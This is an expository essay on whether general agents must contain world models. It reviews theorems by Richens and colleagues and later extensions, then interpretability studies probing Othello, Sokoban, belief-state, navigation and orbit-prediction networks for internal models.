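The good regulator theorems deal with systems that have one job, so a system as simple as a doorstop can satisfy them. An agent that can carry out many different instructions seems more likely to need a model in a serious sense. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent does well enough at a wide range of tasks that take several steps, an observer can work out how its environment behaves by giving it goals and noting what it does first.

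Richens and colleagues infer a model of the environment from an agent's behaviour and goal. This complements two familiar methods. Planning derives behaviour from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from a model and the agent's behaviour.

### Environment, goals and failure rate

Richens and colleagues model the environment as a controlled Markov process, which is a Markov decision process without rewards. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. They assume that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that these probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent always sees which state it is in.

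A "world model" here is a set of estimates of these probabilities, each accurate to within a known error. Anyone with such estimates could predict the results of different plans before trying them, which is what Craik wanted a small-scale model for.

Goals consist of sub-goals, each of which specifies some states or actions and whether the agent must reach them now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of n sub-goals to achieve in order, where n is the goal's depth. A composite goal consists of several such lists, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or do the same with the two rooms swapped. This goal has depth 3 because each list contains three sub-goals.

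The agent is a policy that takes a goal and a history and gives an action, with no randomness. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If the best possible agent would achieve some goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The theorem requires this for every goal up to depth n, but assumes nothing about how the agent works or was trained.

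### Two bets on the same attempts

Suppose the cleaning robot has two actions, "forward" and "back". When it moves forward in the hall, it gets over a raised door sill into the kitchen with probability p, and otherwise stays in the hall. The true value of p is 0.7, but the observer doesn't know this. The robot is in the kitchen, and she gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Move forward now, then try the sill ten times and get over it *at most* k times.
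- Move back now, then try the sill ten times and get over it *more than* k times.

The robot's first action commits it to one of these. It has to return to the hall after each attempt, but with unlimited time a competent robot will always get there eventually. Its chance of success therefore depends only on p, and the goal works like a choice between two bets.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
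|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | back |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | back |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | forward |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | forward |

As k increases, a robot that always takes the better bet switches from "back" to "forward" at k = 7, the median number of successes, so the observer can estimate p as 7/10. A switch at 7 is possible only if p is between about 0.64 and 0.74, and more attempts would narrow the range. The observer uses only the robot's first action for each k, so she doesn't need to watch it try the sill.

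A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 also has to switch at 7, since the worse bet is much less than 90% as good as the better one at both 6 and 7. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could take either bet at those two values, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8.

The observer recovers the whole model by repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state. Richens and colleagues point out that the agent only needs to be good at a small set of either-or goals like these, not at every goal of a given depth.

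The thermostat's "beliefs" changed when an observer chose a different goal for it. Here the observer has less freedom, because the estimates must match the real environment to within a known error. But she still decides how to divide the world into states, and the agent must be able to pursue goals defined by those states.

### How accurate the recovered model is

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each attempt. For an agent with failure rate δ on goals up to depth n, Theorem 1 gives a limit on the error in the estimate p̂:

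|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| True probability p | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.0015 |

In the third row, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but its choices determine p fairly closely. When k is far from the expected number of successes, one of the bets is almost certain to lose, so even a poor agent has to take the other. In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can meet the condition without having learned about rare events.

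Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the theorem's condition in any useful form. The method still worked because the agents with more experience did well on average.

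Deeper goals reduced the error only up to a point. For the most experienced agents, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, then stayed at 0.031 from depth 200 to depth 600. Most of the remaining error presumably comes from the agents themselves, since 10,000 steps give an agent only about 100 tries at each of the 100 combinations of state and action.

The researchers designed each agent to estimate the transition probabilities from its experience and plan with them. Because every agent had a model, the experiment doesn't test whether an agent needs one. The recovery method had no access to the agents' estimates, so the experiment shows that the method works on behaviour alone, but not what it would find in an agent of a different design.

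### Agents with only immediate goals

The result depends on goals that take more than one step. In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at every goal it has to achieve at the next step, its policy puts no limits on the transition probabilities.

If such a robot is in the hall and has to be in the kitchen one step later, it only needs to know which action gives it the better chance. If it chooses "forward", the chances might be 0.7 for "forward" and 0.2 for "back", or 0.1 and 0.05. The two actions might also have the same effect, in which case either choice is optimal whatever the probability is, so the observer can't rule out any value of p between 0 and 1.

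The simplified frog, which only has to snap when something small and dark comes within reach, is close to this case. It needs the right response to each signal, but it can succeed without encoding how likely a snap is to work.

### Adapting to a changed environment

One can also keep the goal fixed and change the environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that adapts well to enough such changes must have learned a *causal* model, which describes the effects of interventions as well as which things tend to occur together.

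A woman looks at a barometer each morning to decide whether to take an umbrella. In ordinary conditions, she only needs to know that low readings and rain tend to go together. But she should ignore the reading if she hears that a child has pushed the needle to "low", and keep trusting it if she moves to a place where low pressure is more common. To respond correctly in both cases, she has to know that air pressure affects both the needle and the rain, and that the needle doesn't affect the rain.

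Richens and Everitt again recover the model by finding where the agent's best decision flips, this time as they mix different interventions in varying proportions. If the agent's decisions are always optimal, the mixtures at which they flip determine the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that affects its success. If it falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may leave out weak causal links. They also show the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such interventions.

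This theorem applies to a narrower kind of task than the 2025 theorem. The agent makes a single decision, which must not affect the conditions that determine whether it succeeds, just as taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. This excludes a robot whose movements change its situation, which the 2025 theorem covers. The best decision must also depend on the environment. The theorem holds except in rare cases where the probabilities happen to hide a causal link.

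Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a lamp and a fan in a house usually come on within the same time step. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination after each action, which is enough to plan for any goal in that house. They don't generally show whether the lamp triggers the fan or the fan triggers the lamp. An agent would need to know this to predict whether the fan will still come on after someone removes the bulb.

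### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to both cases.

For agents that choose at random, the observer looks for the value of k at which "forward" becomes more probable than "back". This requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that tossed a coin for its first action and then did its best would achieve every one of these either-or goals with probability 0.5. That is always at least half the best possible chance, but its choices would reveal nothing about p. Below that limit, the error after N attempts is at most

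√( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.19 with 25 attempts (depth 51) and 0.03 with 500 attempts (depth 1,001). The limits for an agent that doesn't randomise are about 0.11 and 0.02. In both cases the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

Cifuentes proves that the same limit holds when the agent can't fully observe the state. This is odd because it applies even to a robot that can't tell any of its surroundings apart. If such a robot moved at random, it would eventually move forward while in the hall. With no time limit, this completes the ten attempts as well as any other method. The robot only has to get its first action right, which requires knowing which bet is better, and it could achieve the goal without ever finding out that it had.

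Cifuentes points this out himself and mentions two ways the result could fail. A penalty for taking a long time might make it false. The result also depends on defining goals in terms of the true states, which the agent may never observe. If the goals referred only to observations, and every state looked the same, the best policy would not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from the policy.

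His explanation also weakens the conclusion we can draw from the original theorem. A robot that sees everything could pass the test in the same way, by judging the odds correctly and then wandering about. The goals in the proof mainly test whether an agent knows which of two outcomes is more likely, not whether it can navigate skilfully, as the word "general" suggests.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, take a different approach to partial observation by assuming that the environment resets between episodes, so that an observer can recreate a history and query the agent again. If the agent is optimal on a rich enough class of goals, it must encode a predictive model of how its *observations* change. Such a model is closer to the predictive states of the robot at the junction than to a list of hidden states.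 The observer can accept any history that leads to nearly the same belief state, which exponentially reduces the number of samples required and adds only a small, bounded error.

Cifuentes also shows that the goals can be much simpler. Many different sequences satisfy "at most seven successes in ten attempts", but only two satisfy each of his simpler goals, such as getting over the sill r times in a row or failing s times in a row. An optimal robot chooses the first if pʳ is greater than (1 − p)ˢ.

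With p = 0.7, three successes in a row have a probability of 0.343 and a single failure has a probability of 0.3, so the robot chooses the successes. Four successes in a row have a probability of 0.240, so the robot chooses the failure instead. These two choices show that p is between 0.68 and 0.72.

Richens and colleagues had used similar goals in their experiment. Cifuentes proves that the error for such goals shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n if the failure rate is below one half. For imperfect agents this is faster than the original theorem's 1/√n, as he says, but for a perfect agent the original method's error already shrinks as 1/n. The clearer gain is that the agent has to handle far fewer goals, and simpler ones.

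### What a single optimal policy reveals

Most agents don't accept arbitrary goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, say that the goals in the 2025 theorem feel "unnatural", and consider an agent that maximises a single reward. They calculate how much an observer who knows nothing about the environment would learn about it from being told the agent's best policy.

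With m actions in each state and S states, there are mˢ policies that give one fixed action for each state (here the exponent is the number of states). Each of these policies is the best one in an equal share of all possible environments. To see why, take an environment in which moving forward in the hall is best, and swap the effects of "forward" and "back" there. In the new environment, moving back is best. Every environment that favours one policy therefore has a counterpart that favours the other. Learning which policy is best reduces the possibilities to one part in mˢ, which amounts to

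(number of states) × log₂(number of actions) bits

For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this is 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. The transition probabilities of such an environment generally take 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent numbers to specify, so 46 bits is a very partial description. The amount is the same for any non-constant reward that depends on the state, whether the agent counts rewards over a fixed period, discounts later ones or maximises the long-run average. The proof covers only optimal agents that see the whole state and use neither memory nor chance.

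A thermostat illustrates this kind of information. Suppose we don't know what its contact does, but we know that it controls the room's temperature as well as possible. If it closes the contact when the room is cold, we can infer that closing the contact tends to warm the room. The thermostat doesn't have to make this inference or predict anything. Harwood and colleagues accordingly make no claim about the form a model inside an agent would take.

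### What "contain" means

An agent could satisfy the 2025 theorem by looking up its actions in a giant table with an entry for every goal and history. If another agent had the same policy but planned with an explicit model, the observer's method would recover the same transition probabilities from both. So when Richens and colleagues say that an agent "contains" a world model, they mean that an observer can recover the model from the agent's behaviour. It doesn't follow that the agent uses the model, or that any state inside it represents the environment.

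Richens and colleagues accept most of this. They write that the model is "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use", and that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. Their method also recovers how the environment actually behaves, which may differ from how the agent takes it to behave. An agent that had an accurate model but planned badly could fail their condition, and the method might then miss what the agent knew.

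The version in the conference proceedings has a stronger title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but states essentially the same result. "Contain" fits the proof better than "need", which suggests that the agent couldn't act without consulting a model. Both versions still say that a general agent "must have learned" a model, which isn't true of a table that an engineer filled in.

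A complete table is as impossible in practice as Block's conversation machine because, according to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. But the proof uses only a small set of goals. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With 500 attempts at each, a table for the either-or goals needs about a million first actions, plus 380 entries for getting from each state to every other. An engineer who knew the transition probabilities could easily store this table, and the observer could recover all 2,000 probabilities from the stored choices.

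The engineer could also shrink the table. For each transition, the table has a run of one action followed by a run of another, so the engineer need only store the point where the action changes. This reduces a million entries to 2,000 numbers. Each number, divided by 500, estimates a transition probability, so the shorter table is effectively a world model, which the robot uses whenever it has to choose between bets on a transition.

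The two tables produce the same behaviour but differ in what happens when someone interferes with them. Changing one entry in the long table alters the robot's response to one goal. Changing one number in the short table can alter its responses to many goals at once, all in a way that would make sense if p had changed. If someone repaired the sill, one new number would bring the short table up to date, while the long one might need hundreds of corrections. This gives a fairly clear sense in which the second robot *uses* a model and the first does not, but an observer has to open the robots to find out which is which. (Researchers have tried similar interventions on trained neural networks, the next case.)

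An agent with limited memory may therefore be more likely to use something like a model. Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem points to the same conclusion. But this argument depends on how limited the agent's memory is, and the 2025 theorem makes no assumptions about memory limits.

Richens and colleagues argue that because a network's activity determines its actions, the activity of any sufficiently general agent must encode a world model. This doesn't seem to follow, because the agent pursues only one goal at a time, and its activity only has to determine one action. The information that determines its responses to *all* the goals has to be somewhere, but it could be in connections that stay the same while the network runs. Facchin denied that such connections were representations when he discussed the network that distinguished mines from rocks.

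### How far this answers Brooks

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks. They read him as claiming that all intelligent behaviour could come from agents that never learn explicit representations of the world. They conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment, because anyone with the agent could extract the model from it.

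This does remove one reason for avoiding explicit models, which is to spare the agent the difficult work of learning how its environment behaves. An agent with the kind of generality the theorem describes has to learn this anyway, so its designers may do better to give it an explicit model that they can inspect.

The theorem is less of a problem for Brooks's actual position. He objected to "explicit manipulable internal representations", and the long table has none. The theorem also doesn't apply to his robots. Allen and Herbert couldn't accept new goals, and they chose most of their actions from the present situation, which makes them more like the agents in Theorem 2.

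The either-or goals also rule out Brooks's preferred way of coping with the unknown, which is to look again. A robot that knew nothing about the sill could choose well between the bets after trying it twenty times, but its first action commits it to one of them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that where nobody can learn a good enough model in advance, an agent will have to do some of its learning as it acts. A household robot that works this way might clean the kitchen well and still fail their test.

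## Game-playing networks: looking for world models inside trained systems

In the last case, two robots with different tables made the same choices, and an observer had to open them to find out which one used a model. A trained neural network is harder to inspect because nobody decided in advance what the numbers inside it would mean. For each input, the network's layers produce lists of numbers called activations, and each layer works from the results of the ones before it. Training sets the strengths of the connections between layers, and these strengths stay fixed while the network runs.

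Researchers use two main tests to look for a world model in a network's activations. In *probing*, they record the activations for many inputs and train a small separate program, the probe, to predict some fact about the world from them. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry information about that fact, though the network may not use it. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations so that the probe's output changes to a different fact, then check whether the network's output changes as it should if that fact were true.

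Kenneth Li, who led the best-known study of this kind, has compared a network to a crow that follows a board game and calls out legal moves. Probing the network is like finding that the crow has laid out seeds in the pattern of the current board, and intervening is like moving one seed to see whether the crow's next call changes.

### A board that nobody showed the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, and the same disc may do so many times in a game.

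In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its only input was the list of squares where the players had put their discs. It received no information about the rules, the discs' colours or the grid layout of the squares. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, "Othello-GPT" chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another version on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

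They then tried to decode the board from the activations. A linear probe adds up the activations using fixed weights, while a nonlinear probe has an intermediate step.

| Probe | What it reports for each square | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| linear | black, white or empty | 20.4% |
| nonlinear | black, white or empty | 1.7% |
| linear | mine, yours or empty | 0.4% |

A powerful probe might itself compute the board state from any record of the moves that the activations contain. Li and colleagues checked for this by applying the nonlinear probe to an untrained network, where the probe's error rate never fell below 25%.

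The last row comes from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), which found that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. As with the hall light and its two switches, no single weighted sum of these two facts gives the disc's colour. The first linear probe failed because it was trained to classify discs as black or white instead of "mine" or "yours".

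For the intervention, suppose a row contains an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, in that order, and it is black's turn. Black can play in the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the middle disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that row. So the researchers change the activations until the probe classifies the middle disc as black, and check whether the network stops predicting the move.

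Li and colleagues did this for 2,000 positions, half of which could never arise in a legal game. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on each altered board, counting both wrong moves and missing ones. The average was 0.12 errors for the ordinary positions and 0.06 for the impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the intervention. Each wrong move takes the place of a legal one and so counts twice, so 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in every 17 positions. The result for impossible positions is especially hard to explain as memorisation.

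Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler change. They added a fixed list of numbers, v, to the activations x:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is the direction that the probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

The represented board state doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most squares are full by then, so a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. But changing the represented board state still changed the predictions late in the game, so Nanda and colleagues suggested that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves.

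Later work found representations of the Othello board in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) decoded the board with a linear probe, even from a one-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. Because the models learned the game for the experiment, the result is evidence of what such networks can learn from moves rather than of what a language model already contains.

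### Arrows on the floor of a warehouse

Othello-GPT only has to predict legal moves, not win. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push may make the puzzle impossible to solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game Sokoban over 250 million steps. "Model-free" means that its designers gave it no component for predicting the effects of its actions. Yet agents of this type solve more puzzles if they have to wait before their first move, as though using the time to plan.

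Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the results to guide its actions. They first looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Nobody can read these facts off the current board, because they depend on what the agent will do.

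The probes predicted both facts much better from the agent's activations than from the board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows on the squares, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the arrows predicted its later behaviour more accurately.

The researchers then intervened in puzzles that had a short solution and a longer one. They changed the activations to mark squares on the short route "never" and to point the agent, or a box, towards the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

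| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe direction | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe direction | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes worked about a third of the time in most columns, so disturbing the agent is sometimes enough to make it take the longer route. The contrast with random changes is clearest for the box's route in the third layer, where they almost never worked.

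This is good evidence that the agent has a plan and acts on it. The evidence that it *evaluates* plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples of the arrows first marking a blocked route and then changing to a better one. The study also doesn't isolate a part of the network that predicts what each push will do. But the arrows for the boxes already concern future events in the puzzle, and Bush and colleagues don't require a separate predictive model. Their result is harder for an opponent of representation to dismiss than the robot's single bit, because the agent revises its plan before acting on it.

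### A belief state in the activations

The moves of an Othello game determine the board, and the Sokoban agent can see the whole puzzle. When something relevant stays hidden, as with the robot's unreliable lamp, a good predictor may need a belief state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers learn belief states just by predicting the next symbol in a sequence.

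The sequences came from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and produce a symbol at each step. One example repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point in the cycle has to infer whether the 0, the 1 or the random digit comes next.

| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
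|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the last two rows, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is 0 with probability 1/4 in one case and is certain to be 0 in the other. A network that only had to predict the next digit could treat the two cases alike, but it would lose information it needs one step later.

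With three hidden states, every belief corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Shai and colleagues chose a process whose possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They trained a transformer on the process's output, then fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle, and the fractal appeared. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the map put every point near the centre, which shows that the fitting procedure could not produce the fractal by itself.

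A second process had 36 distinct beliefs, many of which gave the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the network's activations matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine the activations from all the layers to see this, and they explain that a network can drop distinctions in its last layer if the next symbol doesn't depend on them.

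This result comes from decoding, not intervention. It also doesn't settle whether the activations are about hidden states or about future symbols. The probability of any future sequence is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief state, so if a linear probe can decode one, the other can often be decoded the same way. The network might equally well have the kind of predictive state the robot could use at the junction.

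The transformers in these experiments were small and the sequences artificial. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides a variable in realistic text, which is closer to ordinary language. A small transformer trained on this text also tracked the probabilities of the variable's values. The paper describes a follow-up by Shai and colleagues in which several hidden processes generated the text together. The network learned a separate belief state for each process, in nearly independent sets of directions.

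*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to search for such patterns in large language models not trained for the purpose. According to the paper, a triangle can appear without any beliefs. For example, if one feature responds to legal documents, another to recipes and a third to computer code, their activations may together span a triangle, although each point reflects only the kind of text and not a mixture of probabilities. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) claims that large models do form belief states from the text in their prompts.

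### Good directions from a bad map

A network might give good answers and contain decodable information about its position but still lack a coherent model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual test of predicting legal moves can miss this. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, they can legally play in any column that isn't full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that chooses at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

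Their alternative tests whether a network correctly groups sequences by the state they lead to. The network should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and different continuations after two that lead to different states. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and journeys based on taxi records. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that allowed for traffic, and some from random wandering.

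| Routes used in training | Legal next turns | Probe finds the location | Score for same state | Score for different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| allowing for traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| random | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

(In the last column, the score is the share of the true differences between two states that the network reproduced. A perfect model would score 1 in both of the last two columns.)

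The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the directions from the network trained on random routes, the map included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

The "same state" score is strict because a pair of routes fails if the network allows even one continuation after one route but not the other, so a small slip counts as much as a serious confusion. To check whether occasional slips could also explain the flaws in the reconstructed map, Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct directions at the network's own error rate. The map reconstructed from these directions was much closer to the real one than the network's map was, which suggests that the network's errors were more than occasional slips.

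The flaws also affected performance. When the researchers replaced 10% of the turns chosen by the network trained on shortest routes with the legal turn that it rated lowest, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 6%. The network trained on random routes still completed 51% of journeys when they replaced 75% of its turns. Training on random routes also shows a network how to continue from places that an efficient route would avoid.

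The same tests support Li and colleagues' main result. The Othello network trained on random games did well at both merging and separating positions, but one trained on tournament games did poorly.

### A different law of gravity for each galaxy

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a network carries over when it learns a new task. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict them almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which depends on the two masses and the distance between planet and sun. If the network had been using Newton's law to predict the orbits, it should have learned to predict the force easily.

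The model's predictions of the force were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit those predictions found a different law for each of five sets of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When the researchers trained another model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

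The transformer's failure to recover Newton's law of gravity doesn't show that transformers can't learn physics. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law, after its designers built in Newton's laws of motion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) treats the reason for the transformer's failure as an open question and also examines assumptions built into the network.

The 2025 paper also returned to Othello. The researchers labelled each possible board 0 or 1 at random, trained the networks further on a small sample, and looked at how they labelled the rest. A network that relied on the board should give two games the same label whenever they reach the same position. The transformer already trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. A transformer with no earlier Othello training scored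 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not helped.

The networks tended to preserve the set of legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The network grouped boards in a way that was good enough for its original task but not for others.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' result, because the two studies tested different things. Li and colleagues' interventions showed that a network uses information about the board to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks rely on the board when they learn something new. Their Othello networks also predicted legal moves only about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Li and colleagues' network, so they may have represented the board less accurately.

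### Recent language models

None of these experiments measures the abilities of current language models, which are far larger and learn from much more varied text. Even the language models that Vafa and colleagues tested in 2024 are now old. GPT-4 solved all of their seating puzzles but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated two sets of clues alike when both allowed the same arrangements.

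*CivWorldBench* (October 2026) tests recent models on simulated worlds with many agents. It treats forecasting what will happen, inferring what is hidden, and predicting the effects of an intervention as separate abilities. A model that is good at the first may still do badly at the others. GLM-5.3 was the best of the models at forecasting quantities, yet it did worse than chance at inferring traits. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did worse than Sol at inferring beliefs and at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect.

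Most of the models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but their estimates of its size were generally worse than always guessing no effect. Some estimates were too high and others too low, so scaling them all by the same factor would not have fixed them. The models also often got intermediate states of the world wrong even when their final answers were accurate.

This resembles the pattern in the taxi and orbit experiments, but *CivWorldBench* examines answers, not activations. A model that gives a poor estimate might therefore lack the relevant information, or might have it and fail to use it. The models also differ from one another, so a single conclusion about all of them would be unsafe.

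### Using a map and making one

The board state encoded in Othello-GPT meets the minimal conditions for a representation. It stands in for a board that the network never receives, and it guides the network's predictions. It can also be wrong. When researchers alter it, it no longer matches the actual game, and the network predicts moves that are illegal on the real board. Hutto and Myin could still reply, as they could about the frog, that the moves are wrong but nothing inside the network is false. Those who accept it as a representation can then ask whether it is a *model*.

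The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that content, rather than format, distinguishes cognitive models. If he is right, we should ask whether the network encodes how the game changes as well as its current state. Nanda and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They could also decode which discs the latest move had turned over, and when they removed this information for one disc, the network's predictions mostly changed to match. If format mattered instead, we might look for something laid out like a board. Li and colleagues found that their probe's weights for neighbouring squares formed a clearer grid in trained networks than in untrained ones, but this doesn't show that the network uses the layout.

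*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* distinguishes two senses of "world model". The first is a model mainly for understanding, which has to capture the entities and mechanisms behind what an agent observes, and the second is a model mainly for predicting what comes next. The orbit network has an excellent world model in the second sense but a poor one in the first.

Beckmann and Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), distinguish several kinds of understanding by what researchers find inside a network. A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures is evidence of conceptual understanding. Othello-GPT's board state is evidence of understanding the state of the world. One of their examples of understanding a principle is a small network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. It trained on 30%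 of the possible sums, and researchers found a general procedure inside it that also worked for the rest. Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding "crystallized" because the network already has the principle. "Fluid" understanding would mean that a network finds a new principle while running.

Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi doubt that tracking states is enough for understanding. According to Wu's *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), they use case studies to ask whether a model of states and transitions captures the insights that explain them. An Othello player knows, for example, that corners are valuable because nobody can trap a disc placed there. A network could track every disc perfectly without learning this.

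Wu credits the network with more than Gupta and Pruthi do, but still finds a limit to what its success shows. Two systems could have the same accurate map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both would answer every question about the map correctly, including new ones. If both then received reports on all 15 possible connections between six places in a new area, one might use the reports to make a new map while the other kept the old one. No test on the original map could have revealed this difference.

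Likewise, a system that can follow a described rule may be unable to find that rule from examples. If given the new map, it may use it perfectly but still be unable to make one from the reports. Wu therefore asks researchers who say a model "learned" something to specify whether it was given the rule or worked it out.

Wu accepts that the interventions on Othello-GPT show a board state with a real role in prediction, but they don't show that the trained network could learn another game from examples. The training process produced the board state from lists of moves alone, but it included a procedure for changing the network's connections, which the finished network doesn't have. Li declined to infer understanding or intelligence from his comparison with the crow.

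The argument shows only that using a model doesn't guarantee the ability to make one, and a particular system may be able to do both. Some systems that solve ARC puzzles, which give a few examples of a hidden rule, use a language model to propose programs and then check each one against the examples. Wu counts solving a puzzle this way as evidence that the whole system can find a rule, but not that the language model could do it without the search and the checking.
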